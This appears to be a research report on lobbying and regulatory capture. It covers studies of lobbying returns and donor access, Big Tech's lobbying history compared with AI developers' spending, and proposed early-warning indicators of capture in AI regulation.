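*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers policies that failed as well as those that passed. Kang identified all 538 energy policies in non-budget bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and followed each one from bill to bill. A policy that fails in one bill can still pass in another, as a solar tax credit did in the bank bailout after failing in an energy bill. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, or 8.4%.

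Lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by an average of 0.05 percentage points. Yet it earned energy companies and their associations an average return of 137% to 152%, because the policies were so valuable. The coal industry spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. If the spending changed the chance of getting its way by just 0.09 percentage points, the expected gain would be:

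0.0009 × $802 million = $722,000

After subtracting the cost, that is a profit of $430,000, or 147%.

The estimated returns depend heavily on Kang's model. Kang could not observe how companies divided their lobbying money among policies or what most policies were worth to them, and inferred both by assuming that companies keep lobbying until another dollar would return less than a dollar. If companies waste money on lobbying, the true returns are lower. The inferred values do have some support. For 27 policies with a published budget, the government planned to spend $736 million on average, close to the model's $770 million for policies directly affecting renewable energy companies.

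| Study | Benefit from $1 | Includes efforts that failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | $221 in tax savings | No |
| Chen and colleagues | $32 in tax savings | No |
| Chirinko and Wilson | $6.65 in lower state taxes | Yes |
| Kang | $1.37 to $1.52 after costs | Yes |

These studies cover different kinds of money and policy, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the two that include failures found much lower returns, and the 22,000% figure is an outlier rather than a typical return on lobbying.

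Kang also found that lobbying works better against a policy than for it. If only one group lobbied, spending $3 million against a policy would lower its chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points, while spending the same amount for it would raise that chance by no more than 0.05 points. Kang warns that this difference may disappear under another version of the model. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying on the failed 2009 US climate bill was also more effective when done by companies that expected to lose from the bill than by those that expected to gain.

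### When the richer side loses

Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists spent four years following the 98 randomly chosen US issues mentioned earlier. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they report that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, and that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy.

One of the issues was a long dispute between banks and credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members. As Leech and colleagues describe, the banks wanted to limit who could join a credit union. They repeatedly lost, even though they had far more money, a large PAC and contacts in every congressional district. Credit unions were popular, and a federal agency's main job was to keep them financially healthy.

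Leech and colleagues attribute the weak link between money and winning partly to alliances. Rich companies often work with poorer citizen groups because they need the groups' public legitimacy, so both sides of an issue tend to have some money. Large spending by one side also draws in opponents. But existing law reflects earlier rounds of lobbying, and an industry that won decades ago now needs only to prevent change, so a four-year study would miss the original victory.

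Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a seemingly opposite result. According to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), they recorded where 30 leading interest groups and the ten industries that lobbied most stood on more than 2,000 policy questions. These positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both results can be right, because money may decide little when well-funded groups oppose each other, while organised groups still do better than an unorganised public. Gilens and Page also measured preference attainment rather than influence.

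### Donors get better meetings

The clearest causal evidence concerns access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports an experiment in which the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned each office to receive an email describing the members as either "local campaign donors" or "local constituents".

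When the email mentioned donations, 12.5% of offices (about eight of 64) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% (three of 127) when it didn't. These counts are small, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. About half of the offices in each group offered a meeting with someone, so mentioning donations led to meetings with more senior people but didn't increase the number of meetings offered.

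The email did not mention donations to that particular member. A company whose executives write large cheques in person could well get better access than this. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, however, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that local governments in five states treated donors better when responding to public records requests. Governments are legally required to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

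The experiment provides almost no evidence about policy, because only nine of the legislators later co-sponsored the bill, and the rate was the same in both groups.

The studies suggest that political spending reliably gets attention from senior people, and that this attention occasionally changes a decision. Opponents' spending cancels some of the effect, and most bills fail anyway. Companies keep spending because even a slightly better chance of a favorable decision is worth more than it costs.

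### When the threat causes the spending

Most comparisons of political spending and policy suffer from reverse causation, because the threat of regulation causes the spending, and from selection, because companies choose which bills and politicians to spend money on. A simple comparison can therefore give an estimate far from the true effect of spending on policy.

Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills to restrict AI companies. Twenty have serious support and would each have a 60% chance of passing if nobody lobbied. The other 80 each have a 5% chance. The companies ignore the weak bills and lobby against the serious ones, which lowers each serious bill's chance to 45%.

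| | Serious bills | Weak bills |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 80 |
| Expected to pass without lobbying | 12 | 4 |
| Lobbied against? | Yes | No |
| Expected to pass in fact | 9 | 4 |

A researcher who knows only which bills the companies fought would see that 45% of those bills passed, compared with 5% of the rest. Lobbying would seem to help bills pass, even though it stopped three from becoming law. Comparing years would lead to the same error. In a year with no serious bills, the companies would spend nothing and few restrictions would pass, so spending and regulation would rise and fall together.

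Selection can also make donations look more influential than they are. If companies give to legislators who already agree with them, donations will correlate with votes even if no donation changes a vote.

Random assignment would remove both problems, but nobody can randomly assign lobbying on a national law. Researchers therefore look for changes in spending or access that are unrelated to the policy at stake, such as the departure of a lobbyist's former boss from the Senate. Another approach uses share prices. In 2007 Congress tightened the rules on lobbying, and *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* found that shares in the companies that lobbied most fell by 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, after adjusting for the wider market. Investors apparently thought lobbying was valuable to these companies, but they may have been wrong, and other news could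 have moved the shares over the 21 days.

### Mortgage lenders before 2008

Banks and mortgage lenders opposed tighter lending rules in the years before the financial crisis. Igan, Mishra and Tressel cite a Wall Street Journal report that two large lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions of dollars on donations and lobbying between 2002 and 2006 to defeat laws against predatory lending.

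*A Fistful of Dollars* (2011) compares lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules with other lenders. Those that lobbied more made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors and expanded their lending faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had grown fastest. The lobbying lenders' stocks did unusually badly when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, and unusually well when the government announced the bailout. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

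One explanation is that lobbying encouraged risky lending by keeping the rules loose and leading lenders to expect a rescue. But lenders that already made risky loans had the most to lose from strict rules, so their risky lending may have led them to lobby. They would also have needed a bailout more, regardless of their political connections.

Igan and colleagues tested other explanations, including that aggressive companies simply lobby more and lend more recklessly. If that were the reason, lobbying on subjects unrelated to mortgages should also be associated with risky loans, but it wasn't. Although this result makes that explanation less likely, it doesn't rule out that some lenders lobbied specifically to protect a risky mortgage business. The study is good evidence that the lenders most active in politics were among the riskiest. It is much weaker evidence that their lobbying stopped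 a law, because it measures how companies lent and not what the government decided.

### Votes and meetings after the crash

Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi (2010) studied how House members voted on two financial crisis laws in 2008. Members were more likely to vote for the law helping homeowners if mortgage defaults had risen sharply in their districts. They were more likely to vote for the bank bailout if they had received more money from the financial industry. Conservative members responded less to both voters and donors.

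The financial industry gives heavily to members who already favour it or who sit on the committees that oversee it, so selection could explain part of the link between donations and votes. Thomas Stratmann's evidence is harder to dismiss because he compared the same House members across two banking votes. Donations mattered in all six of his estimates, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues. A similar study of 35 votes on various subjects found the opposite, so banking, or just those two votes, may be unusual.

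Even if donations changed votes on the bailout, that alone would not make it capture. Many economists believe letting the banks fail would have hurt the public far more than the bailout did. A critic would need to show that a bailout on stricter terms was available and that the industry prevented it.

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, examined the next stage, when agencies wrote the detailed rules. She studied the Volcker rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that limits banks' trading with their own money. Agencies published logs of their meetings on it, which is unusual at such an early stage. Krawiec found that banks, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for the great majority of these meetings. The public sent thousands of letters, but most were copies of a form letter and gave officials little help with the details.

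That is an extreme imbalance in access on the kind of technical question where Culpepper expects business to do best, but it doesn't show what the meetings changed.

### Perhaps regulators believed it too

Regulators may have been lenient before 2008 because they shared the banks' mistaken beliefs, including that house prices would not fall nationwide and that lenders would protect themselves from ruin. Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve until 2006, told Congress in October 2008 that he had been wrong to rely on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

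Some evidence suggests that people in the industry were sincere. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the personal home purchases of managers who worked in mortgage securities. These managers did not sell their houses before the crash, which they might have done if they had expected it, and some bought more property. Bank regulators' career moves also don't support the simple explanation that regulators did banks favours in return for jobs, since more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict.

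Shared error can itself result from influence, however. Regulators may have picked up their beliefs from the bankers, economists and former colleagues they met every week. If so, the industry had influence without pressuring anyone. A researcher could test this by checking whether officials with little contact with banks made the same mistake. If they did, contact with the industry was probably not the main cause. If they had warned of the danger and better-connected officials had overruled them, the case for capture would be much stronger.

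The same problem arises with AI. An official who thinks strict rules would give China the lead may have heard this from a company or reached the view independently.

### What higher spending by AI companies implies

An AI company that spends more on lobbying probably thinks government decisions now matter more to its business. The increase doesn't show that the company is getting the policies it wants, and may be a sign that it is in trouble, as with Anthropic's record spending during its dispute with the Pentagon.

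Nor does a modest budget show that a company's lobbying is harmless. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $7.9 million a year on federal lobbying. Suppose it spent all of this on one law that would gain or save it $1 billion:

$7.9 million ÷ $1,000 million = 0.79%

The spending would pay for itself if it moved the law's chance of passing by about 0.8 percentage points. Outsiders would almost certainly never detect a change that small. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need roughly 19,000 bills that the company had lobbied on and as many comparable bills that it hadn't. This assumes that 8.4% of bills normally pass, as in Kang's data, which covered 538 policies. A study of a few dozen AI bills that finds no link between spending and results therefore can't rule out an effect large enough to more than repay the spending.

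The purpose of political spending matters as much as the amount. If Kang and the climate research are right, a dollar spent on stopping a bill has more effect than a dollar spent on passing one. A company that opposes new AI rules would then get more influence from the same budget than one that supports them.

The effect of political spending also depends on whether companies are spending against each other. Anthropic and Nvidia have lobbied on opposite sides of chip exports, and the two AI super PAC networks spent more than $20 million for and against Alex Bores, so some of that money cancelled out. If the companies came to want the same policies, their influence could grow even if their total spending did not.

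## How did earlier technology companies gain influence in government?

Microsoft and Google did most of their early lobbying expansion after the US government began to investigate them. Facebook (now Meta) and Amazon built large lobbying operations before their first antitrust investigations, and the AI developers have started even sooner after their founding. The older companies have a mixed record. The US has no general privacy law, but they lost major antitrust cases and failed to stop strict laws in Europe.

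### Microsoft goes to Washington

In 1995 Microsoft had one lobbyist in Washington, who worked from a suburban sales office, according to Common Cause's *The Microsoft Playbook* (2000). The company had already settled with the Justice Department in 1994 by promising to change how it dealt with competitors. The department sued in October 1997, alleging that Microsoft had broken that promise, and in May 1998 it brought a much larger antitrust case with 20 states.

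Microsoft's federal lobbying spending rose from $1.18 million in 1996 to $4.66 million in 1999. It also adopted many of the methods that AI companies use now. It gave at least $750,000 to sympathetic think tanks and other groups, and organised customers and shareholders to write to officials. In 1998 it paid for newspaper advertisements carrying a letter that criticised antitrust enforcement, signed by 240 professors who did not know Microsoft was paying.

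Microsoft's rivals also lobbied. Microsoft (1998) complained that they had hired political agents to bring about government intervention, and Oracle paid for the investigation that exposed Microsoft's gifts to think tanks.

Microsoft's boldest effort was to lobby Congress in 1999 to cut the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but Congress refused. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company's break-up. An appeals court threw out that order in 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and the new Bush administration then settled on milder terms. The settlement is the most plausible case of influence, because Common Cause had pointed out before the election that a new administration might go easier on the company. But the appeals court's ruling had also weakened the government's bargaining position.

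The Tunney Act requires companies that settle federal antitrust cases to disclose their contacts with officials about the settlement. A court filing published by the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Microsoft did not comply. A complete list of these contacts would have been rare evidence of who had access to the officials involved in a particular decision. The same rule would apply to an AI company that settled such a case.

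### Did the spending come before the threat?

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of 2025 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. Year 0 is the year a major federal antitrust case or investigation of the company's main business began.

| Company | Year 0 | Year before | Year 0 spending | Year after | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1997, Justice Department suit | 2.4 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 3.1 times |
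| Google | 2011, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | 7.7 | 13.9 | 23.1 | 3.0 times |
| Facebook | 2019, House and FTC investigations | 16 | 21 | 25 | 1.5 times |
| Amazon | 2019, House investigation | 18 | 21 | 22 | 1.3 times |

The 2018 figures for Facebook and Amazon are calculated from growth rates in Public Citizen's *Big Tech, Big Cash*. Later figures may be too low compared with Microsoft's. ProMarket's *The Political Footprint of Big Tech in Five Easy Charts* argues that lobbying disclosures became very inaccurate after 2007, when Congress tightened the rules but the government did not enforce them properly.

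Microsoft and Google tripled their lobbying spending. Facebook and Amazon increased theirs less because they were already among the largest spenders. Most of their growth in spending came before 2019. Facebook had no federal lobbyists until mid-2009, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2013), and Amazon spent only about $2 million in 2010.

The result depends on what counts as the first threat. If year 0 is 2011, when Facebook settled FTC privacy charges, its spending rose nearly elevenfold in two years, from $351,390 in 2010 to just under $4 million in 2012. Google had also faced earlier reviews, including one of its purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2007.

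Google started lobbying in 2003, over copyright, and hired its first full-time Washington employee two years later, according to CNNMoney's *How Google plays the angles in Washington* (2010). It spent $1.48 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2011 and $2.06 million in the second. The FTC inquiry became public at the end of that second quarter. Google then hired a dozen outside firms, according to Liedtke's *Google's 4Q lobbying bill triples to $3.76 million* (2012). By early 2012 its quarterly spending had more than doubled to $5.03 million, by Consumer Watchdog's count.

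Google's spending therefore rose before the inquiry, but much faster afterwards. Google was also fighting a bill against online piracy in late 2011, so the inquiry wasn't the only cause. But Congress shelved the bill in January 2012, and Google's spending peaked that quarter.

### AI developers at the same age and the same revenue

Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying looks unusually high for its age. It spent $3.1 million in 2025, when it was four years old, while Google and Facebook had no recorded federal lobbying at that age. OpenAI's spending looks ordinary or even low for its age. It spent $3.0 million when it was ten years old, compared with the equivalent of $4.2 million for Google at the same age.

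The next table compares companies at about the same revenue. The older companies' figures are in 2025 dollars, and OpenAI's are double its totals for the first half of 2026.

| Company | Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Lobbying ($ million) | Lobbying as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2007 | 26 | 2.3 | 0.009% |
| Microsoft | 1997 | 23 | 4.3 | 0.019% |
| Facebook | 2015 | 24 | About 13 | 0.05% |
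| OpenAI | 2026 | 25 | 4.4 | 0.018% |

Google's lobbying figure comes from Gawker's *Google's Aspen junkets for FTC commissioners* and is the least certain of the four. Facebook's figure is an average for 2014 to 2016, calculated by subtracting its spending in other years from the ten-year total of almost $81 million in a Washington Post analysis.

As a share of revenue, OpenAI's lobbying spending is close to Microsoft's in the year the Justice Department sued Microsoft, about twice Google's and about a third of Facebook's. Anthropic's revenue grew too fast in 2026 to match the company with a single year. If Anthropic kept spending on lobbying at its second-quarter rate of $7.9 million a year, it would match Microsoft's share with annual revenue of about $42 billion, and Facebook's with about $15 billion.

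Comparing companies by revenue is fairer than comparing them by age. ProMarket reports that companies typically enter politics once they reach a certain size, and AI developers have reached that size much sooner than earlier companies did. A comparison by age mostly measures how fast a company grew. Comparing by revenue still requires care, because Facebook spent more than five times as much as Google at a similar size. By 2015 Facebook had already been through a privacy case, while in 2007 Google was still four years away from its main antitrust fight.

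### What happened to Google

The FTC closed its inquiry into Google's search business in January 2013 without suing, and Google agreed to change some practices voluntarily. According to Statista's *Google Spends Millions to Fend Off Antitrust Case*, the company had increased its lobbying by 70% in 2012.

The FTC's decision not to sue Google looks like the older companies' clearest success. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some FTC staff had recommended suing over several practices, though not over how Google ranked search results, which was the main complaint. The agency's economists had advised against a suit. The commissioners may have responded to lobbying, or they may have found the economists more convincing.

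Google spent more than $21 million on lobbying in 2018, a record that Bloomberg reported in *Google Spent $21 Million Lobbying an Increasingly Tech-Nervous Washington in 2018* (2019). It had cut that spending to $7.53 million by the time the Justice Department sued it over search in October 2020. Federal judges ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and in 2025 that it had illegal monopolies in advertising technology.

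Google avoided a suit after record lobbying spending and faced one after deep cuts. This is weak evidence that lobbying protected it, because there are only two cases, the political mood had changed, and the Justice Department had been investigating since 2019. Google's lobbying also had little to do with the judgments themselves, since judges decide on evidence presented in court.

### Privacy in Washington, digital laws in Brussels

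The lack of a general US privacy law may be a bigger victory. The Washington Post calculated that seven technology companies spent nearly half a billion dollars on federal lobbying from 2010 to 2019. Congress adopted no new laws to limit the industry during that time, despite repeated scandals.

However, legislators also disagreed about whether a federal privacy law should override stronger state laws and whether people should be able to sue under it. Donations don't help much to separate these explanations. In 2020, 134 of the 142 members of the four committees responsible for privacy and antitrust received money from large technology companies' PACs or lobbyists, according to Public Citizen. Since almost every member received money, receiving it can't explain why some pushed for strict laws and others didn't. Public Citizen notes that some recipients led the toughest investigations.

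The European Union adopted its main data protection law, the GDPR, in 2016, and the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act in 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) found that the industry was spending nearly €100 million a year on EU lobbying while the two later acts were under debate. The companies may have softened these laws but did not prevent their adoption.

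In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen data protection and AI rules. A researcher who stopped counting in 2022 would have missed this partial reversal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, found that the package closely matched industry requests. Of the 138 participants in five workshops the Commission held while preparing it, 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society. But Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister advising the Commission, had already called for simpler digital rules in 2024, so the match alone doesn't show that companies caused the change.

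Enforcement has weakened too. In March 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, reportedly to avoid US retaliation. A year earlier, a senior Meta lobbyist had said the company would ask President Trump for help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. This leverage depends on the US government and does not appear in Brussels lobbying budgets.

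### The latest count in Brussels

The most recent count, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), produced with Corporate Europe Observatory, puts the declared lobbying spending of the 23 biggest technology spenders at €73 million a year, up 57.8% since 2020. Euro area prices rose by roughly a quarter over that time, so spending grew by about a quarter after inflation. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

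The researchers compiled the figures in four steps:

1. They took every company and trade association that declared at least €1 million in the EU's Transparency Register on 11 May 2026. They left out law firms and lobbying consultancies to avoid counting fees twice.
2. They removed 16 of the 189 entries as implausibly high, mostly organisations with few lobbyists or meetings.
3. They sorted the remaining 173 into industries.
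4. They added up the lowest figure in each declared range, such as €500,000 for a range of €500,000 to €599,999.

The same groups reported €151 million in October 2025, but that count also included smaller spenders, so the €73 million does not show a fall in spending. The broader count was €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Spending kept growing after the EU passed its strictest digital laws, while the Commission considered loosening them.

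The two groups believe the totals are too low, because they use the bottom of each range and some companies declare too little. But when they complained about suspicious entries in 2025, register staff made €47.7 million of corrections, of which 95% was reductions or deletions and only €2.45 million was lobbying that companies had failed to declare. Because the register contains overstated as well as understated entries, researchers should check unusually high entries as carefully as low ones.

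### What Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon brought to AI policy

In 2025 Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $57.3 million on federal lobbying, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That was about nine times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent together. The table compares spending in 2025 with spending in the latest available year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to estimate how much of this capacity predates the AI boom. Figures are in millions of 2025 dollars.

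| Company | Before ChatGPT | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.5 (2020) | 26.3 |
| Amazon | 22.9 (2021) | 17.9 |
| Google | 11.4 (2021) | 13.1 |
| Total | 58.8 | 57.3 |

The earlier figures come from Statista for Meta and from The Washington Times (2022) for Amazon and Google. The 2025 figure for Google covers all of Alphabet, so Google's actual growth may be smaller than it appears.

Adjusted for inflation, these companies spent no more on lobbying in 2025 than they had before AI became a major political issue. They already had almost all of their present lobbying capacity when they entered AI policy, and presumably moved some of it from older issues.

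A company that built relationships with politicians while lobbying on privacy or visas can also use them to lobby on AI. Public Citizen quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that PAC donations bring invitations to politicians' events, and that "out of that ongoing effort a relationship evolves and emerges and solidifies". Smith said he sometimes calls members of Congress he doesn't know, and they help because his staff have always come to their events.

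This inheritance is better evidence of access than of influence. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon failed to get a ban on state AI laws through the Senate in 2025. Anthropic, which had no such history, won changes to California's SB 1047 less than four years after its founding.

Lobbying reports could be used to measure more precisely how much the older companies rely on lobbyists they already had. A researcher could list the lobbyists whom Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon now assign to AI bills and count how many lobbied for the same company before November 2022.

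## Which indicators would give early warning of regulatory capture?

The most useful early warnings of regulatory capture would probably come from regulators' conduct, such as decisions that overrule their technical staff in a company's favour. Companies' spending is easier to track, but it rises for many reasons. For frontier AI, there is little regulatory conduct to examine, because the main laws are new and Congress has not given any agency general authority over the most capable models.

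### Turning capture into events

Nobody can check the prediction that "AI regulation is becoming captured". If a watchdog makes it in 2026 and Congress passes a weak law in 2028, the watchdog can call the law proof and an opponent can call it a sensible compromise. A useful forecast names an event, a date and the document that will settle the question. For example:

- By the end of 2027, an agency exempts a frontier AI company from a requirement after the agency's own technical staff advised against it in writing.
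- An enforcement body takes fewer actions in 2027 than in 2026, while the number of known violations rises.
- By the end of 2027, a standards body drops a requirement that a company opposed and publishes no technical reason.
- The minimum standards due under the White House accord on 31 January 2027 require nothing that all six companies weren't already doing in September 2026.

An agency can also favour a company by doing nothing, which leaves no decision to examine. In those cases, researchers can treat a missed legal deadline as the event to examine.

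Researchers can score forecasts of dated events. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and a 70% forecast scores 0.09. Over dozens of events, the scores would show which indicators had helped.

None of these events is capture by itself. Technical staff can be wrong, and the definition in Carpenter and Moss (2014), *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, requires a repeated shift that the industry intended and caused. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, uses a less demanding test and would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts health, safety and environmental policies that the regulated companies proposed. A watchdog could set a threshold for this, such as eight of ten disputed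 decisions going the companies' way. The threshold would be much easier to check than intent, but it would also flag agencies that agreed with companies for good reasons.

A forecast should also state how severe the capture would be. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, distinguish weak from strong capture by subtracting the harm capture does from a regulation's net benefit. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60. If capture destroys 30 of the benefits, the public still gains 10, so the capture is weak. If it destroys 50, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the rule, so the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare but that most or perhaps all regulatory systems suffer some weak capture, so forecasters who don't say which kind they mean could defend almost any probability.

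### Four tests for an indicator

A good early-warning indicator changes before capture occurs, is more common where capture follows than where it doesn't, becomes public while people can still act, and is hard for companies and officials to evade. The table scores six familiar measures on these tests, from 0 (fails) to 2 (passes). The scores are judgements, and reasonable people could differ by a point on many of them.

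| Indicator | Moves first | Separates cases | Timely | Hard to evade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Prompt reports, but spending also rises when a company is in trouble |
| Election money | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Comes before votes, but donors favour candidates who already agree, and some donors stay hidden |
| Job moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clear link to favours among patent examiners, but not among bank regulators |
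| Research funding | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Grants preceded similar comments, but tax returns can take two years and free computing leaves little trace |
| Standards seats | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Industry has a large presence even on committees that reject its proposals, and JTC 21 publishes no list |
| Preference attainment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Public, but only after the decision, and companies can ask for more than they want |

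The table has no column of totals because a good score on another test can't make up for a zero on separating cases. An indicator that is equally common in captured and uncaptured agencies gives no warning, however promptly it appears.

Job moves score only 1 for timing because the patent examiners had already done favours for their future employers by the time the public could learn of the moves.

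Preference attainment does not easily distinguish capture from cases where companies deserved to win. The New Rambler Review article criticises Susan Webb Yackee's study of US transport rules for this reason. She inferred capture from businesses' heavy involvement and consistent success, but the data would look the same if businesses had simply made better arguments.

Spending still helps show where to look. According to POGO, members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills. Nobody can follow all of them closely, and the companies' lobbying reports list the ones they care about.

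### Indicators from the regulator's side

An agency's technical staff and budget, relative to the industry's, show whether it can check what companies tell it. A good measure would be the ratio of people who test models for the government to people who test them for the developers. No regular public series gives both numbers. Sriram Krishnan and other technical staff had left the White House by June 2026, which shows the direction of change in one office but not the size of the gap between government and industry.

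Data on the share of officials' meetings held with industry are available in Brussels. In 2023, industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' recorded meetings on AI, but that figure needs a baseline. If the same officials held 75% of their meetings on farming with farm businesses, 77% for AI would be ordinary.

The 0-to-3 score for how officials learn key facts can measure their dependence on company data. In the United States, federal testing of unreleased models relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it scores 1. California's law requires developers to report serious incidents, so it scores 2.

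Enforcement per violation is the number of enforcement actions divided by the number of known violations. If an agency acts on 20 of 40 known violations one year and 15 of 60 the next, its rate falls from 50% to 25%. But if its inspectors had searched less thoroughly in the second year and found only 30 violations, the same 15 actions would have kept the rate at 50%. The count of violations should therefore also draw on outside sources, such as court findings, incident reports and investigations in other countries. Laws on frontier AI are too new to provide a meaningful rate.

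Elections can change enforcement too. As Moss and Carpenter describe, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees and public attention affected how strictly the US mine safety agency acted, in addition to the industry's influence. A fall in enforcement after a change of government is more suspicious if enforcement didn't also fall at other agencies under the same government.

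The opinion gap is the difference between what the public wants and what governments do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", while Americans are demanding regulation. He overstates how one-sided the money is, since Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. To measure the gap, a researcher could list AI proposals that most people support in polls and count how many become law within two years. The researcher would also need the rate for other subjects as a comparison, because most popular bills fail.

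A wide gap between agency policy and public opinion doesn't necessarily indicate capture, because a divided legislature can also cause one, and voters can want rules that would harm them. A narrow gap is more informative because it makes capture less likely. If an agency does what both industry and most voters want, public opinion is enough to explain its decision.

### Why complex subjects favour industry

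McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when an agency knows much less than the firms it regulates. The paper starts from the debate that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when some reformers wanted to break up large banks, opponents wanted the government to stay out, and a middle group wanted to keep the industry's structure and strengthen the agencies that monitored it.

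His later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), develops the argument in four steps:

1. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm.
2. The firm knows what different rules would do. The agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself.
3. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.
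4. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use that work against it.

An AI developer might test a new model less thoroughly if it expects a regulator to use the results to block the release. In McCarty's 2014 version, the advantage a firm gains from its knowledge ("expertise rents") can even lead a legislature to prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry.

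This model requires no bribes or threats, and the regulator may be trying to serve the public throughout. Moss and Carpenter point out that relying on the industry may sometimes be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. They also note that complexity doesn't always lead to this result. They argue that in US drug regulation, the information that regulation produces outweighs the problem.

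The New Rambler Review article questions two of McCarty's assumptions: that an agency can get accurate knowledge if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second assumption fits AI particularly badly. Barnett argues that the field understands AI development so poorly that it may be impossible to recognise a point of no return. If companies don't know the risks either, an agency that relies on them will adopt their mistakes as well as their preferences.

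McCarty's argument implies that a shortage of technical staff is a sign that a regulator is vulnerable to capture, not evidence that capture has happened. It also implies that a fall in voluntary safety reporting is ambiguous, because the company may feel safe enough to ignore the regulator or may fear a regulator that has become stricter.

Dickinson also expects agencies without enough expertise to turn to the industry for it. He adds that slow, cumbersome rulemaking pushes agencies towards guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. Indicators that cover only formal rules would miss decisions made in these ways.

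### How little a common warning sign proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning sign should change an estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 agencies will become captured within five years, so the starting probability is 5%. A sharp rise in lobbying occurs at 80% of the agencies that become captured, but also at 40% of the others.

| | Become captured | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
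| Lobbying rises sharply | 40 | 380 | 420 |
| No sharp rise | 10 | 570 | 580 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The probability of capture, given the rise in lobbying, is:

(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.42 = 9.5%

The sign nearly doubles the probability of capture, but more than nine out of ten warnings are still false because uncaptured agencies, though less likely to show the sign, far outnumber captured ones.

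A rare sign can be much more informative than a common one, even if it misses most cases of capture. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agencies become captured, and that 40% of those 50 overrule their technical staff in a company's favour, compared with 2% of the other 950. The sign then appears at 20 agencies that become captured and 19 that don't, so observing it raises the probability of capture from 5% to 51%.

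If both signs appear and are independent, the probability is about 68%. They may not be independent, because a single controversial bill could cause both the lobbying and the dispute with technical staff. In that case, the second sign would add less evidence.

The starting probability matters just as much. If analysts are testing for weak capture and half of all agencies have it, the same rise in lobbying moves the estimate from 50% to 67%. Two analysts with identical evidence could report 9.5% and 67% because they define capture differently.

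### Asking firms about capture

In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed about 3,000 firms in 20 formerly communist countries about their dealings with the state (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000, *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture*). The survey asked about firms' direct experience, whereas most earlier measures of corruption relied on outside experts.

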